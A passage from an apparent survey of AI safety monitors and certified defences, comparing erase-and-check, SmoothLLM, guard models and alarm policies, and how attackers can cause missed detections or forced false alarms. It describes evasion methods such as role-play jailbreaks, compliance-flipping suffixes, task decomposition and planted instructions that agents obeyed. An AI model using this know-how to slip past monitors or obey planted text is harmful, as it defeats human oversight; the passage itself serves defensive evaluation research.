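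Erase-and-check also makes this attack easier. It checks the whole request as well as shortened versions, so E(P) is at least F(P) for every P. Any text that forces a false alarm from the filter also forces one from erase-and-check, and the shortened versions give the attacker more chances. For example, "How do I kill a frozen computer process?" is harmless, but erasing its last three words leaves "How do I kill a". An attacker could look for an insertion that is harmless as a whole but looks dangerous once its ending is erased.

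The opposite rule would pass a request if any shortened version looked safe. That would keep short additions from getting harmless requests blocked, but it would also pass a harmful request whose dangerous part came at the end.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

A certificate protects only against the kinds of change it covers. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on 100 prompts that used ordinary language, such as role-play and invented scenarios, to get forbidden answers. The harmful meaning was spread across the whole prompt, so erase-and-check had no strange string to remove.

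Without a defence, six language models gave forbidden answers 13.33% of the time on average. With erase-and-check, the rate was 13.16%, whether it could remove 10%, 30% or 50% of the text. The filter classified every shortened version of a prompt the same way. This is consistent with erase-and-check's proof, which assumes that removing the attacker's added text leaves a request the filter can recognise as harmful.

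Pratap and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in them and takes a majority vote over the answers. The attacks' average success rate rose slightly, to 15.17%. On Microsoft's Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 38%, but with 30 combinations of model and defence, some increases could be due to chance. The study largely left out refusals of harmless requests, so its results don't show whether the defences reduced or increased false alarms.

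SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks tend to lose effectiveness gradually, and proposed a guarantee based on probabilities instead. This guarantee may more accurately describe attacks with fragile added strings, but a role-play prompt can remain understandable after many spelling changes.

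### When resisting one attack invites another

A proof that a classifier's verdict will not change can be correct even when the verdict is wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers of handwritten digits that had been trained to keep the same answer when an attacker slightly altered an image. But some small alterations turn a 3 into a 5, and then the answer should change.

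One classifier was certified to keep its answer on 87% of test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues changed images within that limit so that people would often read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of 100 images altered by a program. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, it agreed 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits.

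The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed every image within the limit showed the same digit. Training classifiers to ignore larger changes made them worse at detecting when the digit had changed. Training on slightly rotated and shifted images helped, but not enough to resist both attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues call the two weaknesses excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Either weakness can cause false alarms or misses. Harmless noise may change an overly sensitive monitor's verdict in either direction. An overly invariant monitor may still label a picture "safe" after someone adds a small weapon to it, or "unsafe" after someone removes the weapon.

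The researchers also proved that measuring distance in a way that always matches people's judgments is as hard as the classification task itself. This is a problem for text, where one word can turn a safety warning into dangerous advice. If the allowed edits can change what a text means, no monitor can give the same verdict on every version and always be right. Their experiments used very simple images, so the percentages don't predict how guard models would perform.

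*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026) later found another conflict between blocking harm and allowing harmless requests, in attacks that split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions. The same question might complete a dangerous plan in one conversation and be ordinary homework in another.

A monitor that sees only the latest question can't distinguish an attack from a harmless conversation that ends with the same question. Such a monitor provably can't guarantee both that no such attack succeeds and that it remains useful in the harmless conversation. A fixed window of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the important clue may come earlier. A monitor designed only for safety can meet that goal by refusing everything.

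Memory can resolve the conflict in theory. La Malfa and colleagues describe a system that updates a compact record after every message, though a perfect version may need exponentially many possible records. An attacker in a shared conversation might also exploit the memory by sending an early message that makes the monitor treat everyone's later questions as suspicious. The theory does not cover that attack.

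### Designs compared

The designs below protect against different errors, and several protect against one by making another easier.

| Design | Misses | Forced false alarms | Dictated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any monitor alarms | Fewer | More | Little protection |
| Alarm only if all monitors alarm | More | Fewer | Some protection if labels must match |
| Majority of different monitors | Fewer if most resist the attack | Fewer if most resist the attack | Protects labels better than text |
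| Randomized smoothing | Certified for small changes | Certified for small changes | Certified for labels, within the same limit |
| Erase-and-check | Certified for short additions | Easier | No certificate |
| Monotone detector | Prevented when attackers only add features | Easier | Only two labels to choose from |
| Decision from a trusted record | Outsiders' comments have no effect | Outsiders' comments have no effect | Outsiders can't dictate the decision |
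| Fixed labels in place of free text | No direct protection | No direct protection | Fewer reports to choose from |

The one-sided designs often follow from an explicit assumption. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) consider attacks in which "adversaries only attempt to induce false negatives". They provide certificates for one sensitive class, such as malware, with much less computation than competing methods need. As with monotone malware detectors, the assumption fails where attackers can alter other people's content.

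A system can use different designs for different consequences of an alarm. Any one monitor's alarm might be enough to hold a file for a further automatic check, while deleting the file or suspending an account could require agreement from all the monitors and evidence the attacker can't alter. An attacker could then delay harmless files more easily than frame their owners. To limit those delays, the further check has to be fast enough to handle a large number of forced alarms.

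### What recent evaluations measure

A monitor's false alarm rate measured without an attacker can be a very poor guide to how often an attacker can force false alarms. For the four guards that Shi and colleagues attacked, the rate rose from at most 0.4%, after filtering, to around 80%.

Most evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still measure only the ordinary false-alarm rate. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a rate of 4.80% on harmless requests containing words such as "kill". *SelfGrader* (2026) reports no false alarms in a test that included maths, programming and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a monitor wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless requests on average, but up to 6.1% in one collection of general instructions.

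These tests are useful to honest users, who would otherwise face needless refusals. But nobody altered the harmless requests to search for a false alarm, so even the results on deliberately difficult wording show only how the monitor handles a fixed list of examples.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-known monitors for blocking chatbot misuse. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested for misses caused by attackers by having people spend thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a chatbot past its restrictions. They measured false alarms on ordinary traffic, where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. That result doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to get another person's request blocked.

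Attack tests can be one-sided too. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a short added ending that changed the verdict from "violation" to "compliant" in 70.8% of cases that broke the rules. This figure covers only missed detections, not forced alarms.

Results on published examples may also be too optimistic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, the guard with the highest overall accuracy was right on 91.0% of public test prompts but only 33.8% of new ones. An operator should therefore test both kinds of error on content the developer has not used.

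### Alarm policies and harmless controls

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied how an operator turns a monitor's scores into decisions about a whole task. A monitor may check an AI agent many times before it finishes. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in ten checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

A false-alarm rate that seems acceptable for one check can therefore interrupt two tasks in five. An attacker gains from the same effect, since a 20% chance of forcing a false alarm at each check would let them interrupt about 89% of ten-check tasks.

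Gao also found that a monitor with a good overall score can perform poorly at the threshold an operator would use. One monitor had a 92.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen dangerous run above a harmless one. Yet when Gao set its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained a dangerous run. Other thresholds, set for a 10% false alarm rate, produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% in the test.

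Setting a reliable threshold takes more harmless examples than some studies have. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmless tasks will cause an alarm, an operator needs at least

log(0.05) / log(0.95) ≈ 58.4,

or 59 independent harmless examples. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so the method declined to set a threshold.

Even enough examples would not protect against an attacker, because the calculation assumes that future harmless tasks come from the same distribution as the examples. An attacker would choose unusual tasks. Gao measured ordinary false alarms and lists adaptive attacks among the open problems.

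*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) came closer to measuring false alarms caused by attackers. It tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. Some records contained a malicious instruction that the agent had obeyed. In the matching harmless records, the agent had refused the same instruction and completed the user's task.

A monitor that reacts only to suspicious text can't tell the record of an agent that obeyed planted instructions from the record of one that refused. Monitors that scored the content had a 52% chance of rating an obedient agent above one that refused, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For monitors that scored the agent's actions, the chance was 99%. This is a good reason to check what an agent did before blaming it for text someone else planted.

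The result does not show how often an attacker could force an alarm. A score near 50% can mean that a monitor flags both kinds of record or neither. The planted instructions were also meant to control the agent, and an attacker who wanted to trigger the monitor would probably write something else. Pramod and colleagues keep false alarms on the harmless records below 10%, but they do not search for changes that would cause more.

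### Measuring both errors under attack

A two-sided evaluation needs separate tests on harmful and harmless content. Let A(x) again be the set of versions of x that an attacker can produce. The two rates to measure are

miss rate = Pr[some x′ in A(x) gets "safe"], for harmful x, and

forced false alarm rate = Pr[some x′ in A(x) gets "unsafe"], for harmless x.

Tests for missed detections and tests for forced false alarms should allow different changes, since attackers can usually alter their own content much more freely than someone else's. Using the same small edits in both would underestimate misses or overestimate forced false alarms.

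*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) already defines an error rate in this way. It describes a system that certifies a photo as real or declines to judge it. The researchers set a stricter threshold for an attacker who alters a generated picture to get it certified. But when they measure how many real photos are certified, they don't let an attacker alter those photos. Someone could try to discredit a real photo by making the system decline to certify it, and their definition would not count that as an attack.

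No experiment can try every possible change, so a successful attack establishes only a minimum failure rate, while a certificate establishes a maximum for the changes it covers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two for a detector of network attacks. The detector's measured resistance was higher than its certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the attack tests left out cases that the detector had already got wrong. The attacks were also developed on a substitute model, so an attacker with direct access to the detector might do more damage.
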